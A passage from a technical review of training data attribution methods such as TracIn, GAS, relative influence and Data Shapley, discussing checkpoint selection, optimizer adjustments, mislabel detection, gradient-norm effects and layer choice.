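The exact scores also depend on the order of training. If the step on B comes first, B receives 0.255 and A only 0.088. The two examples teach the model some of the same thing, so whichever comes first gets more of the credit. Pruthi and colleagues argue that checkpoint scores improve on the idealized definition in this respect, because they ignore an order that would differ in another run. The example gives this view some support. Averaged over the two orders, the exact scores are 0.134 for A and 0.200 for B. The scores from the starting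 checkpoint also rank B above A, although the exact scores for this particular run have the opposite ranking.

### Which checkpoints carry information

Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints after the loss stops fluctuating early in training, while it is falling steadily, and choosing more of them where it falls fastest. After convergence the gradients are tiny and add little, so they warn that using only the final model could give noisy results.

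They tested this advice on their MNIST classifier by correlating TracInCP scores for 100 test images with the first-order scores computed at every training step. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint did. Adding checkpoints improved the agreement, and checkpoints from periods of rapid loss reduction improved it more than evenly spaced ones. The test shows which checkpoints best reproduce the step-by-step scores, but not which ones best predict the effect of the training data.

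Rankings also differ between checkpoints. In an experiment with wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the highest-ranked tenth of the data contained more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the model learns different classes at different times. If so, a ranking from a single checkpoint favours the classes the model was learning at that point.

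*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a similar pattern in image generators, with gradients that are unstable early in training and carry little information near convergence. It also reports that some examples have an unusually large gradient at one checkpoint, which alone makes them look influential for many test images. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) follows the 2020 advice closely by monitoring the validation loss and keeping three checkpoints from points where it has dropped substantially.

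To save computation, many comparisons ignore this advice. For example, the "TracIn" results in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) use only the final checkpoint. With one checkpoint, the learning rate is a constant factor, so the score ranks examples exactly as Grad-Dot does. *dattri* (2024), a software library of attribution methods, describes Grad-Dot as this special case. A poor "TracIn" result in such a comparison is therefore evidence against Grad-Dot at the final model, and may be only weak evidence about a sum along the training run.

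### Changing the formula for Adam

The derivation so far assumes plain gradient descent, but most large networks train with Adam or its variant AdamW. The first-order approximation itself works with any small update. The predicted drop in test loss is

−g_t(z′)·(θ_{t+1} − θ_t),

and gradient descent is the case where the update is −η_t times the training gradient. Adam instead keeps a running average m_t of past gradients and a running average v_t of their squares, with one entry per parameter. Its update is −η_t m_t/(√v_t + ε), where ε is a small constant and the division is entry by entry. The predicted drop becomes

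η_t g_t(z′)·[m_t/(√v_t + ε)].

The change can matter a lot. In the two-example problem, suppose Adam takes its first step on B. With the usual correction for averages that start at zero, and ignoring ε, dividing by √v_t turns the gradient (4, −1) into (1, −1). The step moves the two weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the prediction on the test input (1, 1) doesn't change, yet the gradient-descent formula gives B a score of 0.3.

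Dividing the drop among training examples is also harder. The average m_t contains gradients from earlier batches, so an example keeps moving the parameters in later steps that don't use it. Each example also affects v_t, which changes how far the other examples' gradients move the parameters. Pruthi and colleagues say the derivation should be adapted to the optimizer, but they expect TracInCP to keep the same form in practice. They used that form on a house-price model trained with Adam.

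More recent measurements count against this expectation. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with AdamW and retrained them with single examples left out of single steps. They compared the observed effects with two estimates, one that assumed gradient descent and one that followed AdamW's updates. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, the rank correlation with the observed effects rose from 0.372 to 0.734 when the formula matched the optimizer. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model at its lowest learning rate, it rose from 0.330 to 0.665. The gradient-descent estimate is more elaborate than TracIn because it also accounts for later training steps, but TracIn makes the same assumption about each update.

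Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, derive a score close to the Adam formula above. To make the contributions of a batch additive, they hold Adam's accumulated averages fixed when calculating what the current examples add, and they use a linear approximation for the scaling by √v_t. They report a correlation above 0.99 between this score and the actual changes in loss. For the gradient-descent formula they report 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. They also used repeated retraining to estimate each training example's value under each optimizer, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.058. Some of that disagreement may be noise, because such estimates vary between runs even with a single optimizer.

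### The mislabelling experiments

Pruthi and colleagues evaluated TracIn mainly by its ability to find wrong labels. They trained a model on correctly labelled data, changed the labels of 10% of the training examples to the incorrect class that the model scored highest, and trained a new model on the altered data. They then ranked the examples by self-influence, expecting each mislabelled example to be a strong proponent of itself.

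The CIFAR-10 experiment used a ResNet-56 classifier and every 30th checkpoint. The first 20% of TracInCP's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points and an expected 20% for a random order. All three methods used only the last layer. Correcting the labels that TracInCP found also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two. Weighting every checkpoint equally instead of by its learning rate made little difference.

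On MNIST the model was small enough to use the gradients of all parameters, and TracIn again did best. Using scores computed at every step uncovered wrong labels slightly faster than using scores computed only at checkpoints. The comparison with influence functions is less reliable here, because Pruthi and colleagues had to approximate the inverse Hessian with a procedure that sometimes failed to converge and produced noisy scores.

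These results are good for label cleaning, but they reveal little about attribution between different examples. An example's TracInCP score on itself is the sum of η_i‖g(z; θ_i)‖² over the checkpoints, so it measures only the length of that example's gradients and doesn't compare it with any other example. *dattri* notes that Grad-Cos gives every example a self-influence of exactly 1, so these scores can't rank examples, even if Grad-Cos matches training examples to test examples well.

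For the last layer, the squared gradient length is ‖d‖²‖h‖², where d is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label and h is the vector of features. A large value mostly means that the model was wrong about the example at that checkpoint. This also suggests why TracInCP did so much better on CIFAR-10. The final model reached 99.6% accuracy on the corrupted training set, so it had learned at least 96% of the wrong labels, and most of the errors that could have identified the mislabeled examples had disappeared. TracInCP could use checkpoints from before the model had learned those labels, while the other two methods used only the final model. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of gradient products from the benefit of using earlier checkpoints. A ranking by average training loss over the same checkpoints would have been a useful control.

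Gradient length isn't a reliable sign of a wrong label either. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out that a mislabelled example's gradient can point against those of the clean examples and still be shorter than theirs, so self-influence misses it. Results also vary between training runs. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) repeated the test with 50 sampled models on small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the share of wrong labels found varied widely.

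Trained models tend to be most sensitive to mislabelled examples, so an attribution method that finds none of them would be suspect. Wei and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in binary classification datasets and measured each example's effect by further training. On one dataset, these effects separated the flipped labels from the clean ones almost perfectly. But even finding every mislabelled example doesn't show that a method can correctly identify which training examples shaped a particular prediction.

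For predictions on other inputs, Pruthi and colleagues give examples, which they explicitly say are not an evaluation. They applied TracInCP to a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million ImageNet images, using three checkpoints, and left misclassified training images out of the lists. Most proponents had the same label as the test image. The opponents of a church were castles, and those of a chameleon included a related lizard but also broccoli and jackfruit. For a microphone misclassified as a band-aid, the top proponents showed a different style of microphone, so adding more varied pictures might help. In a text classifier, the opponents of an article about the Spanish politician Manuel Azaña were articles about artists, two of whom had also been involved in politics. Such lists can help people decide what to check in the data, although any measure of visual or topical similarity might have produced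 many of the same examples.

### Is leave-one-out the right target?

Pruthi and colleagues think predicting the result of leave-one-out retraining is the wrong goal, so they don't try to show that TracIn does it. Their main objection is the problem with duplicates described earlier. They add that influence functions need moderately precise convergence to approximate retraining, and developers rarely train modern networks even that far. TracIn explains how the loss fell during a run, whether or not the run converged.

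TracIn doesn't treat duplicates evenly, however. If training takes two steps on A instead of one step on each example, the first step lowers the test loss by 0.180 and the second by 0.115. If A were in the training set twice, the two copies would therefore get different scores depending only on their order. In *Simfluence*, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) criticize TracIn for this. They criticize influence functions for the opposite problem, splitting credit so thinly that a hundred examples of an essential fact could each rank below one example of something minor. Their alternative predicts the test loss over a whole training run and lets an example reduce the loss by a percentage as well as by a fixed amount, so the same example has a smaller effect when the loss is already low. In language-model fine-tuning, it predicted final losses with about twice the rank correlation of existing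 methods, including TracIn, but it has to be fitted to records of earlier training runs.

More fundamentally, TracIn ignores how a step changes the steps after it. In the two-step run, TracIn gives A a score of 0.180. But if training had skipped A, the step on B would have started from a larger error and lowered the test loss by 0.255 instead of 0.146. The final loss would have been 0.245 instead of 0.174, so skipping A raises it by only 0.071. Skipping B raises the final loss by 0.146, the same as B's idealized score, because no step comes after it. B therefore affects the final loss more than A does, although A has the higher score.

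Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, take this effect as the target. They call it trajectory-specific leave-one-out: remove an example from one step, keep all the other batches in the same order, and measure the change in the final loss. The idea goes back to work by Hara and colleagues in 2019, a year before TracIn. For an example used at step s, the first-order estimate is

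η_s g_T(z′)ᵀ [Π_{t=s+1..T−1} (I − η_t H_t)] g_s(z),

where H_t is the Hessian of the loss on batch t and I is the identity matrix. Removing an example shifts the parameters, the shift changes the next gradient by H_t times its size, and the next step then corrects part of it. Each factor in the product applies one such correction. TracIn has no such factors, and it takes the test gradient at step s instead of at the end of training. In the two-step run, this estimate gives 0.065 for A and 0.124 for B, somewhat below the true effects of 0.071 and 0.146 but in the right order.

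Wang and colleagues approximate each Hessian with products of training gradients instead of computing it. An early example's effect then equals its own gradient term minus a correction for each later example, and the correction is larger when the two examples' gradients are more similar. An early text about quantum computing therefore loses more of its influence on the final model if many similar texts follow it than if few do. TracIn would give the text the same score in both cases.

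Following a change through later training steps also introduces errors. Deng and colleagues found that even the estimate with the correct optimizer reached a rank correlation of only 0.205 for a small MNIST network at a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.786 at 0.00001. Accuracy was nearly perfect for examples used just before the end of training and fell as the number of remaining steps grew. TracIn's gradient product corresponds to looking zero steps ahead. When Deng and colleagues used scores that look ahead to select training data, a moderate number of steps worked best, and the best number rose from 5 to 25 as the learning rate fell.

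*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) expresses the competing methods in a common form. Each method places an operator between the training gradient and the test gradient to describe how the parameters respond when the training example's weight changes. For a single step, the operator is the learning rate times the identity, which gives a plain gradient product. For a model at a stationary point, it is the inverse Hessian. The methods therefore estimate different kinds of influence and give different answers to the two-example problem. B's step matters more in a run that stops after two steps, but in a run to convergence, only removing A does any harm.

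### Data Shapley for a single training run

Gradient products also appear in work based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's payoff fairly among its members. It averages what each member adds to the possible subgroups of the others. Applying it to training data normally means retraining on a very large number of subsets. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) instead applies it to each training step separately. The members are the examples in the batch, and a subset's payoff is the drop in validation loss if only that subset contributes to the update. An example's value for the run is the sum of its values over the steps.

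To first order, the drop is a sum of separate terms, so an example adds the same amount to every subset. Its Shapley value is then just its own term, η_t g_t(z)·g_t(z′), with the batch size absorbed into the learning rate. This is exactly TracIn. (The paper counts a drop in loss as negative, so its scores have the opposite sign, and it uses the name "TracIN-Ideal" for this first-order score.)

The Shapley value also gives a rule for dividing a batch's exact loss change among its examples, which the idealized score lacked. Suppose A and B form a single batch, and the update is 0.1 times their average gradient. The test loss falls by 0.219. With only A's contribution to the update it would fall by 0.095, and with only B's by 0.139. A's share is 0.088, the average of the 0.095 it adds alone and the 0.080 it adds on top of B. The same calculation gives B a share of 0.131. The first-order shares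 are 0.100 for A and 0.150 for B. The second-order version of the method adds a Hessian term for the interaction between the examples, and it gives the exact division here because the loss is quadratic. In a batch with many near-copies of an example, the interaction term lowers the value of each.

Wang and colleagues compute the first-order scores during training, from quantities that backpropagation already produces, with almost no extra running time. This removes the need for checkpoints, which they consider a serious weakness of TracInCP because the results depend heavily on which ones the user picks. However, the validation data must be available before training starts, the same restriction that led Pruthi and colleagues to use checkpoints. The connection to the Shapley value also doesn't resolve the objection about later steps. Each step's payoff is measured from the parameters that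 training actually reached, so the guarantee of fair division applies only within a step. It doesn't cover what would have happened if an example had been absent from the whole run.

They tried the method on a GPT-2 model trained on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, again using the gradient-descent formula to approximate Adam. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values. Retraining without the negatively valued texts took around 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss, whether they used first-order or second-order values, so the interaction term brought little benefit here. Scores too inaccurate to explain a single prediction can apparently still be good enough to filter a large dataset, where errors on individual texts partly average out.

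## Why outliers and high-norm examples dominate the rankings

Grad-Dot and TracIn often return the same few training examples for very different test inputs. Most of these are outliers, wrong labels or examples that the model fits badly, so they explain little about any particular prediction. They rank highly because a dot product is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

g(z)·g(z′) = ‖g(z)‖ ‖g(z′)‖ cos(g(z), g(z′)).

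The norm of a training example's gradient, ‖g(z)‖, is a factor in its score against every test example. A training example with a very large gradient norm therefore gets a large positive or negative score unless its gradient is almost perpendicular to the test gradient. For a fixed test example z′, the norm ‖g(z′)‖ scales all training examples' scores equally at a single checkpoint, so it doesn't affect their ranking there.

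### Where long gradients come from

In the last layer, the gradient's length is ‖d‖‖h‖, where d is the error vector and h is the feature vector. For a two-class softmax that gives the correct label probability p, the error vector is (p − 1, 1 − p), with length √2(1 − p). An example with p = 0.01 therefore has an error vector 99 times as long as one with p = 0.99. If their feature vectors are equally long and the well-fitted example's gradient points exactly along the test gradient, the badly fitted example still scores higher whenever its gradient's cosine with the test gradient exceeds about 0.0101.

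*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) proves a general version of this for models with a single output. For squared loss, logistic loss and similar convex losses, an example with a lower loss always has a smaller derivative with respect to the output. With more than two classes there are exceptions. For example, if the first class is correct, predicted probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give an error vector of length 0.71, while probabilities of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 give a higher loss but an error vector of length only 0.67.

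A gradient can also be long because of the input. In the two-example regression problem, A and B start with the same error, but B's input makes its gradient longer.

Pruthi and colleagues left misclassified examples out of their lists because such examples have long gradients, which make them score strongly for many different test inputs. But this filter still admits examples that the model barely classifies correctly. A training example classified correctly with probability 0.51 has an error vector 49 times as long as that of an example with probability 0.99. The filter also removes any misclassified example that did cause the prediction in question.

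### Relative influence

Influence functions have the same problem despite the inverse Hessian, because g(z′)ᵀH⁻¹g(z) is also proportional to the length of the training gradient. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) illustrates this with a linear classifier in two dimensions. One outlier was the most influential training example for a large region of test inputs, and one of five other high-loss examples was the most influential everywhere else.

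They propose to compare training examples under a fixed limit on how much the model may change. As in the derivation of the influence function, changing the weight of example z by ε moves the parameters by about −εH⁻¹g(z). If they may move by at most δ, the largest allowed |ε| is δ/‖H⁻¹g(z)‖. Multiplying this by the size of the influence function gives the largest possible change in test loss:

δ |g(z′)ᵀH⁻¹g(z)| / ‖H⁻¹g(z)‖.

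Dropping the constant δ and restoring the sign gives the first version of relative influence. An outlier that would move the parameters a long way gets only a small change in weight, so its score depends on the direction of the move. The score is the cosine between the test gradient and the parameter change that giving z more weight would cause, multiplied by the length of the test gradient, which doesn't affect the ranking. The sign is chosen so that helpful examples score positively.

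The second version limits the expected squared change in the loss over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's predictions. For a model trained by maximum likelihood, this means dividing the influence by the square root of the example's self-influence. The result is again a cosine, but with lengths and angles measured using the inverse Fisher information matrix instead of the inverse Hessian.

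Barshan and colleagues tested the idea on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 10,000 test images, they collected the five training images with the most positive influence. The influence function returned only 4,869 distinct images, and the model gave them a mean probability of 0.511. Relative influence returned an average of 26,430 distinct images, with a mean probability of 0.928. Its explanations were therefore much more specific to the test image and used more typical training examples.

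Specific explanations are not necessarily more accurate. Barshan and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on MNIST and, for each of 100 test images, removed the top-ranked training example and retrained with the same random seed. Removing the examples ranked highest by influence functions changed the parameters and training losses about ten times as much as removing those ranked highest by relative influence, so the outliers did have large effects on the model. Barshan and colleagues consider these outliers useful for debugging but unsatisfying as explanations for end users, who may lose confidence in a model if many different predictions are explained with the same odd examples.

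### Influential examples with short gradients

Ranking by gradient length also hides well-fitted examples that matter. Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrate this with a deliberately, unrealistically easy task. They trained ResNet9 classifiers on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane". The classifiers always predicted "airplane" for new zeros, but their predictions were close to random when the zeros were left out of training. The 150 zeros were clearly responsible, yet none of the methods tested, which included influence functions, representer points, TracIn and TracInCP, consistently placed zeros among the five most influential examples, and influence functions ranked frogs at the top.

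The zeros look alike and are easy to learn, so training on them quickly reduces the loss on all of them. For most of training, their loss was several orders of magnitude lower than that of the photographs, and their gradients were correspondingly small. A low score for any one zero may correctly predict the result of leave-one-out retraining, because 149 similar images would remain, but it doesn't show that the whole group is unimportant.

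Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to replace every gradient in an attribution score with a vector of length one in the same direction. Applied to TracInCP, this gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), shown here without the constant batch size:

GAS(z, z′) = Σ_i η_i cos(g(z; θ_i), g(z′; θ_i)).

GAS sums Grad-Cos scores over checkpoints, weighted by the learning rate. Unlike relative influence, it needs no Hessian. In the experiment with zeros, the normalized versions of all the methods consistently ranked zeros in the top five, and GAS did best.

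### Normalizing at each checkpoint

One could instead calculate TracInCP as usual and divide only the total by the square root of the product of the two examples' TracInCP self-influences. Like GAS, this would remove the advantage of examples with long gradients, but unlike GAS, it would still give more weight to checkpoints where the gradients are long.

The two-step run from the previous section shows the difference, with the checkpoints before and after both steps and a learning rate of 0.1. The cosine between B's gradient and the test gradient changes from 0.51 at the first checkpoint to −0.51 at the second because the step on B overshot its target.

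| Score over both checkpoints | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| TracInCP | 0.270 | 0.213 |
| TracInCP, normalized after summing | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| GAS | 0.20 | 0.00 |

B's score in GAS is zero because B's two cosines cancel. If the normalization comes after the sum, B keeps a positive score because the first checkpoint, where the errors were larger, still dominates. The zero happens to match the effect of removing B from a run to convergence, but it is wrong for the two-step run, where the step on B lowered the test loss by 0.146.

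The length of the test gradient does not affect the ranking at a single checkpoint, but it determines how much each checkpoint counts when scores are summed across checkpoints. Hammoudeh and Lowd calculate this gradient using the label that the final model predicts. The gradient tends to be longest early in training, when the parameters are still partly random, and at checkpoints where the model predicts a different label. Normalizing it gives relatively more weight to checkpoints where the model already predicts its final answer confidently. This contradicts the advice of Pruthi and colleagues to favour periods when the loss is falling quickly. Apart from the learning rate, normalizing also gives full weight to late checkpoints, where the gradients are tiny and their directions may be mostly noise.

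Gradient length also varies between layers. In a ResNet9 with a planted backdoor, the first convolutional layer and the last linear layer contained 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient norm of the test images that triggered the backdoor. A layerwise version of GAS therefore normalizes each layer's part of the gradient separately, so that these two layers don't dominate the similarity score.

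To check whether normalization also helps on ordinary data, Hammoudeh and Lowd removed the top-ranked training examples for a chosen CIFAR-10 test image, retrained 20 models and counted how often they misclassified that image. Across five pairs of classes and every fraction of data removed, the normalized scores did at least as well as the original ones. This test provides stronger evidence than a list of plausible-looking images because it measures how the selected examples affect the prediction. But it removes examples in groups, so it doesn't show that each example's score is accurate.

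Normalization has since become common. Hanawa and colleagues had already found that Grad-Cos did well in retrieval tests. TrackStar, an attribution method for language-model pretraining, also scales gradients to unit length.

### What the cosine discards

In a model with one output and squared loss, cosine similarity discards the size of the prediction error and keeps only its sign. A training example with an error of 0.001 then gets the same score as one with the same input and an error of 1, although a gradient step on the second moves the parameters a thousand times as far.

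The normalized version of representer points loses information in a similar way. Hammoudeh and Lowd keep only the sign of each example's coefficient, so the ranking within a class depends only on the similarity of the last-layer features, and no longer on how hard each example was to fit.

GAS also lacks TracIn's connection to the drop in test loss. Its rankings can still be useful, but the size of a score doesn't measure how much an example contributed.

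Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that examples with large gradients have large effects on the model, but they object that existing scores depend almost exclusively on gradient length. Their survey illustrates how large the effect of one example can be, using points near the line y = 2x and a single outlier at x = 5, y = 1.2. Adding the outlier turns the least-squares line so far that it predicts all the training values badly. In least-squares regression, there is no limit to how far one such point can move the parameters, and cosine similarity would hide this effect because it ignores gradient length.

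### When a long gradient is the signal

The examples that make poor explanations are usually the ones people want to find when they look for bad data. Self-influence is useful for this because it squares the gradient's length, which turns the hundredfold differences described above into ten-thousandfold ones. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) measured self-influence on English, Hindi and Bengali text and found higher averages for text with jumbled words than for clean text. English text from a mismatched domain also had high self-influence, so a filter based on gradient length could discard good but unfamiliar text along with the noise.

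Examples with high self-influence aren't always isolated. In a model of Californian house prices, Pruthi and colleagues found that self-influence was highest in densely populated areas and lowest in sparsely populated ones. They interpret high self-influence as a sign of memorization, and consider it reasonable for the model to memorize examples in areas with many houses.

Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, drop the test gradient from the search for harmful data. They assume that most training examples help a converged model and that the harmful minority have unusual gradients. They compute the gradient of every training example at the final model and apply an outlier detector. One option is an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the points that take few splits to separate from the rest. The other two options flag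 gradients with a large L1 norm (the sum of the absolute entries) or a large L2 norm (the ordinary length). Ranking by L2 norm gives the same order as Grad-Dot self-influence.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small neural network on two interlocking half-moon shapes, with wrong labels on 20 of the 250 training points. The network's accuracy was 90% before they removed the flagged points and retrained it.

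| Method | Accuracy in identifying wrong labels | Test accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 norm | 98% | 87% |
| Isolation forest | 96% | 96% |
| Influence function, exact Hessian | 90% | 90% |
| TracIn | 82% | 91% |

Flagging nothing would score 92% in the first column, so a high score there can be misleading. TracIn and the exact influence function scored below 92%, while gradient length identified the wrong labels almost perfectly. Yet removing the points with the largest norms lowered test accuracy, though only by three predictions on a test set of 100 points. Finding wrong labels and choosing what to delete are different tasks. Correctly labelled points near the boundary between two classes can also have long gradients, and the model may need them.

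### Norms that come from the training procedure

In diffusion image generators, a gradient can be long for reasons that have little to do with the training example, because its length depends strongly on a randomly chosen timestep. These models learn to remove noise from images. In each training step, the timestep determines how much noise to add to the image, and the model learns to predict that noise.

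*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* examines this in a model trained on 10,000 artworks. At one checkpoint, an image's rank by gradient length had a 0.7 correlation with how close its timestep was to the one that produced its longest gradient. The authors then took 500 images with TracIn scores near zero for a random test image and recomputed the scores using each image's longest-gradient timestep. The same images rose by an average of 4,287 places in the ranking by size of influence.

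TracIn's score does reflect what happened in that run, because a step with a larger gradient moved the parameters further. But another run would draw different timesteps, so the score is a poor measure of the image's lasting importance. The paper's solution, Diffusion-ReTrac, normalizes the gradients, and the results for different test images then overlap much less.

### A direction that test gradients share

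An example can still score highly for every test input after normalization. If the test gradients all have a component in the same direction, a training gradient that points that way will have a positive cosine with each of them, whatever its length.

Han, Liu and colleagues found this pattern in music generators (*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, 2026). They fine-tuned four models on 30,000 ten-second segments of music, generated 480 pieces with each model and scored every segment against every piece. They then put the scores for each piece on a common scale and averaged each segment's scores over all the pieces to get its "global influence". The table shows the share of the total variance in scores that these averages explain. Chance alone would give about 0.002.

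| Method | MusicGen-S | MusicGen-L | InspireMusic-Base | InspireMusic-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.106 | 0.131 | 0.360 | 0.403 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.106 | 0.128 | 0.359 | 0.401 |
| TracIn | 0.135 | 0.139 | 0.454 | 0.651 |
| TRAK | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.042 | 0.036 |

Removing gradient length made almost no difference. In the largest InspireMusic model, 40% of the variance in Grad-Cos scores came from some segments generally scoring higher or lower than others across all the generated music.

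If each test gradient is scaled to length one and d is the average of the resulting vectors, then a training gradient's average cosine with the test gradients equals the dot product of its unit vector with d. If the test gradients pointed in unrelated directions, d would be close to zero. In the four models, the length of d ranged from 0.19 to 0.29, so a training gradient pointing exactly along d would have an average cosine of 0.19 to 0.29 with the generated pieces.

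Han and colleagues report that, for both Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos, global influence has a rank correlation of almost 1 with alignment to d and of at most 0.15 in absolute value with gradient length. As they note, the first correlation largely follows from the definitions. The second is weaker evidence than it seems, because a long gradient raises positive scores and lowers negative ones, and these effects can cancel in a correlation. The nearly identical rows for Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos are better evidence that alignment matters more than length.

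TRAK reduces the global share much further because it gives less weight to directions in which many training gradients are large. This is a form of curvature correction, which Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos lack.

However, high global scores partly reflect real influence. When Han and colleagues removed the 10% of segments with the highest global Grad-Dot scores and repeated the fine-tuning, the models assigned lower probability to the generated pieces than after removing a random 10%. The differences in average log-likelihood per token were small, between 0.0009 and 0.015. The researchers want to use attribution to pay musicians, and they suggest separating a segment's contribution to the model as a whole from its contribution to a particular piece. Paying by the raw score would send part of every payment to the same recordings regardless of what the model generated.

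### Ranking by norm alone

To see how much of an attribution result is due to gradient norm, researchers can rank the training examples by norm alone, without using the test behaviour, and check how often this finds the right examples. A method meant to trace a particular behaviour should do clearly better than this control.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, applied this control to reinforcement learning with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of responses (rollouts) to each prompt and reinforces those with higher rewards than the rest of the group. Nautiyal first taught the model a weak association between the made-up words "frobnitz" and "QZXBT", then gave a bonus reward to some responses containing "QZXBT" during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement steps. The task was to find these responses, using one gradient for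 each training step. Each score below is the fraction of the top k responses that had received the bonus, where k is the total number of responses that received it.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method (of GAS, TracInCP and a TRAK-style score) | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient norm alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The control, gradient norm, did slightly better than the attribution method in two of the three runs. Without it, the method's result, more than four times better than chance, would have looked like successful attribution. GRPO divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation within the group, and a group whose responses all receive the same reward contributes no gradient. The planted bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with large gradients were often those with planted responses.

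Normalization did not help: cosine and dot-product scores gave the same precision to three decimal places. All the methods had mainly identified the steps in which the model learned anything. Among those steps, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance, as did a random ranking. None could have done much better, because all the responses in a step shared one gradient.

Nautiyal therefore also computed separate gradients for newly generated responses at a saved checkpoint and controlled for fluency, since responses with the planted word had become the most probable ones. Gradient direction then separated responses with the planted word from the others in two of the three runs. Gradient norm also separated them in two runs, but not the same two. Generating new responses from one of the checkpoints changed a positive result for direction into one indistinguishable from chance. The signal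 was more consistent in the gradients of the planted word's tokens, whose cosines with a target built from uses of the word were between 0.11 and 0.30 in all three runs. Those few tokens contribute much less to the gradient of a whole response than the rest of the text does. The experiment covers only one small model and one artificial behaviour, so the same approach may not work for a trait such as flattery, which is spread over many words.

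## Which layer or representation to compare

The full gradient of a model with a billion parameters takes about 4 GB per example, so most researchers compare only part of it, such as the gradient of the last layer, of the word embeddings or of a small add-on called an adapter. Others compare activations or text embeddings instead of gradients, which avoids the backward pass.

### Three tests of a similarity measure

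Hanawa and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2020. They put 14 measures through three tests, using logistic regression and neural networks on six datasets of images, text and tables.

The model randomization test ranks the training examples for the same test input twice, once with the trained network and once with a randomly initialized one. The two rankings should have a rank correlation near zero. If a measure returns the same examples for an untrained network, it can't be explaining what the trained one learned.

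The identical class test, described in the first section, requires the top-ranked training example to have the class the model predicted. The identical subclass test is harder. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two new ones and trained a model on the merged labels alone. The test requires the top-ranked example to come from the same original class as the test input. If cats and frogs both belong to merged class 1, the top-ranked example for a picture of a cat should still be another cat.

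| Measure | Randomization test | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Grad-Dot | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

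The scores are average success rates. Grad-Dot and the influence function scored poorly because they kept selecting the few training examples with extremely long gradients, the problem discussed in the previous section.

On the subclass test, the last hidden layer scored barely higher than the raw inputs. Training on merged labels does little to keep cats and frogs apart just before the network's output. Comparing all the hidden layers together raised the score to 0.738. The difference from Grad-Cos was small compared with the variation across experiments. But the all-layer measure failed the randomization test, because on some datasets it ranked the training examples similarly with trained and untrained networks.

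### Why the class test favours gradients

A classifier computes its activations from the input alone, so they contain no information about the example's label. The gradient does contain it. For logistic regression, the outer-product form from the first section gives

Grad-Cos(z, z′) = cos(d, d′) cos(h, h′),

where h is the input to the layer and d is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The entry of d for the labelled class is never positive, and the other entries are never negative. For two examples with the same label, cos(d, d′) therefore can't be negative, while for two different labels it can. With only two classes, it is exactly 1 or −1.

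In the two-example regression problem, changing A's target from −1 to +1 leaves the input cosine at 1, because A's input is still identical to the test input. But A's Grad-Cos at the starting weights falls from 1 to −1, which correctly predicts that a step on A would now increase the test loss.

The class test is easy for Grad-Cos because Hanawa and colleagues calculate the test gradient using the model's predicted label, which is the label the test checks for. The activation measures don't use this label. If the search were limited to training examples with the predicted label, any activation measure would pass every time. The gap between 0.888 and 0.996 therefore shows the value of knowing the labels, not necessarily that gradients find more relevant examples.

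The subclass test is fairer because the merged label doesn't distinguish cats from frogs. Hanawa and colleagues found that cos(d, d′) alone scored near chance on it, so Grad-Cos's score of 0.753 must come from the rest of the gradient.

Both tests measure plausibility, meaning whether an explanation would convince a user, rather than an effect on training. Only the randomization test concerns faithfulness to the model, and it is a weak requirement, because a measure can depend on the trained weights without identifying the examples that influenced those weights. Finding out whether the top-ranked examples affected the model requires removing them and retraining.

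### The cancellation effect

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) compared layers in text classifiers and concluded that the last layer, then the usual choice, was a poor one. The paper attributes this to a cancellation effect, in which many training examples can have large gradients for the same parameter that point in opposite directions, so the parameter hardly moves. TracIn still uses each of those large gradients, so most training examples get a large score from a parameter that barely changed.

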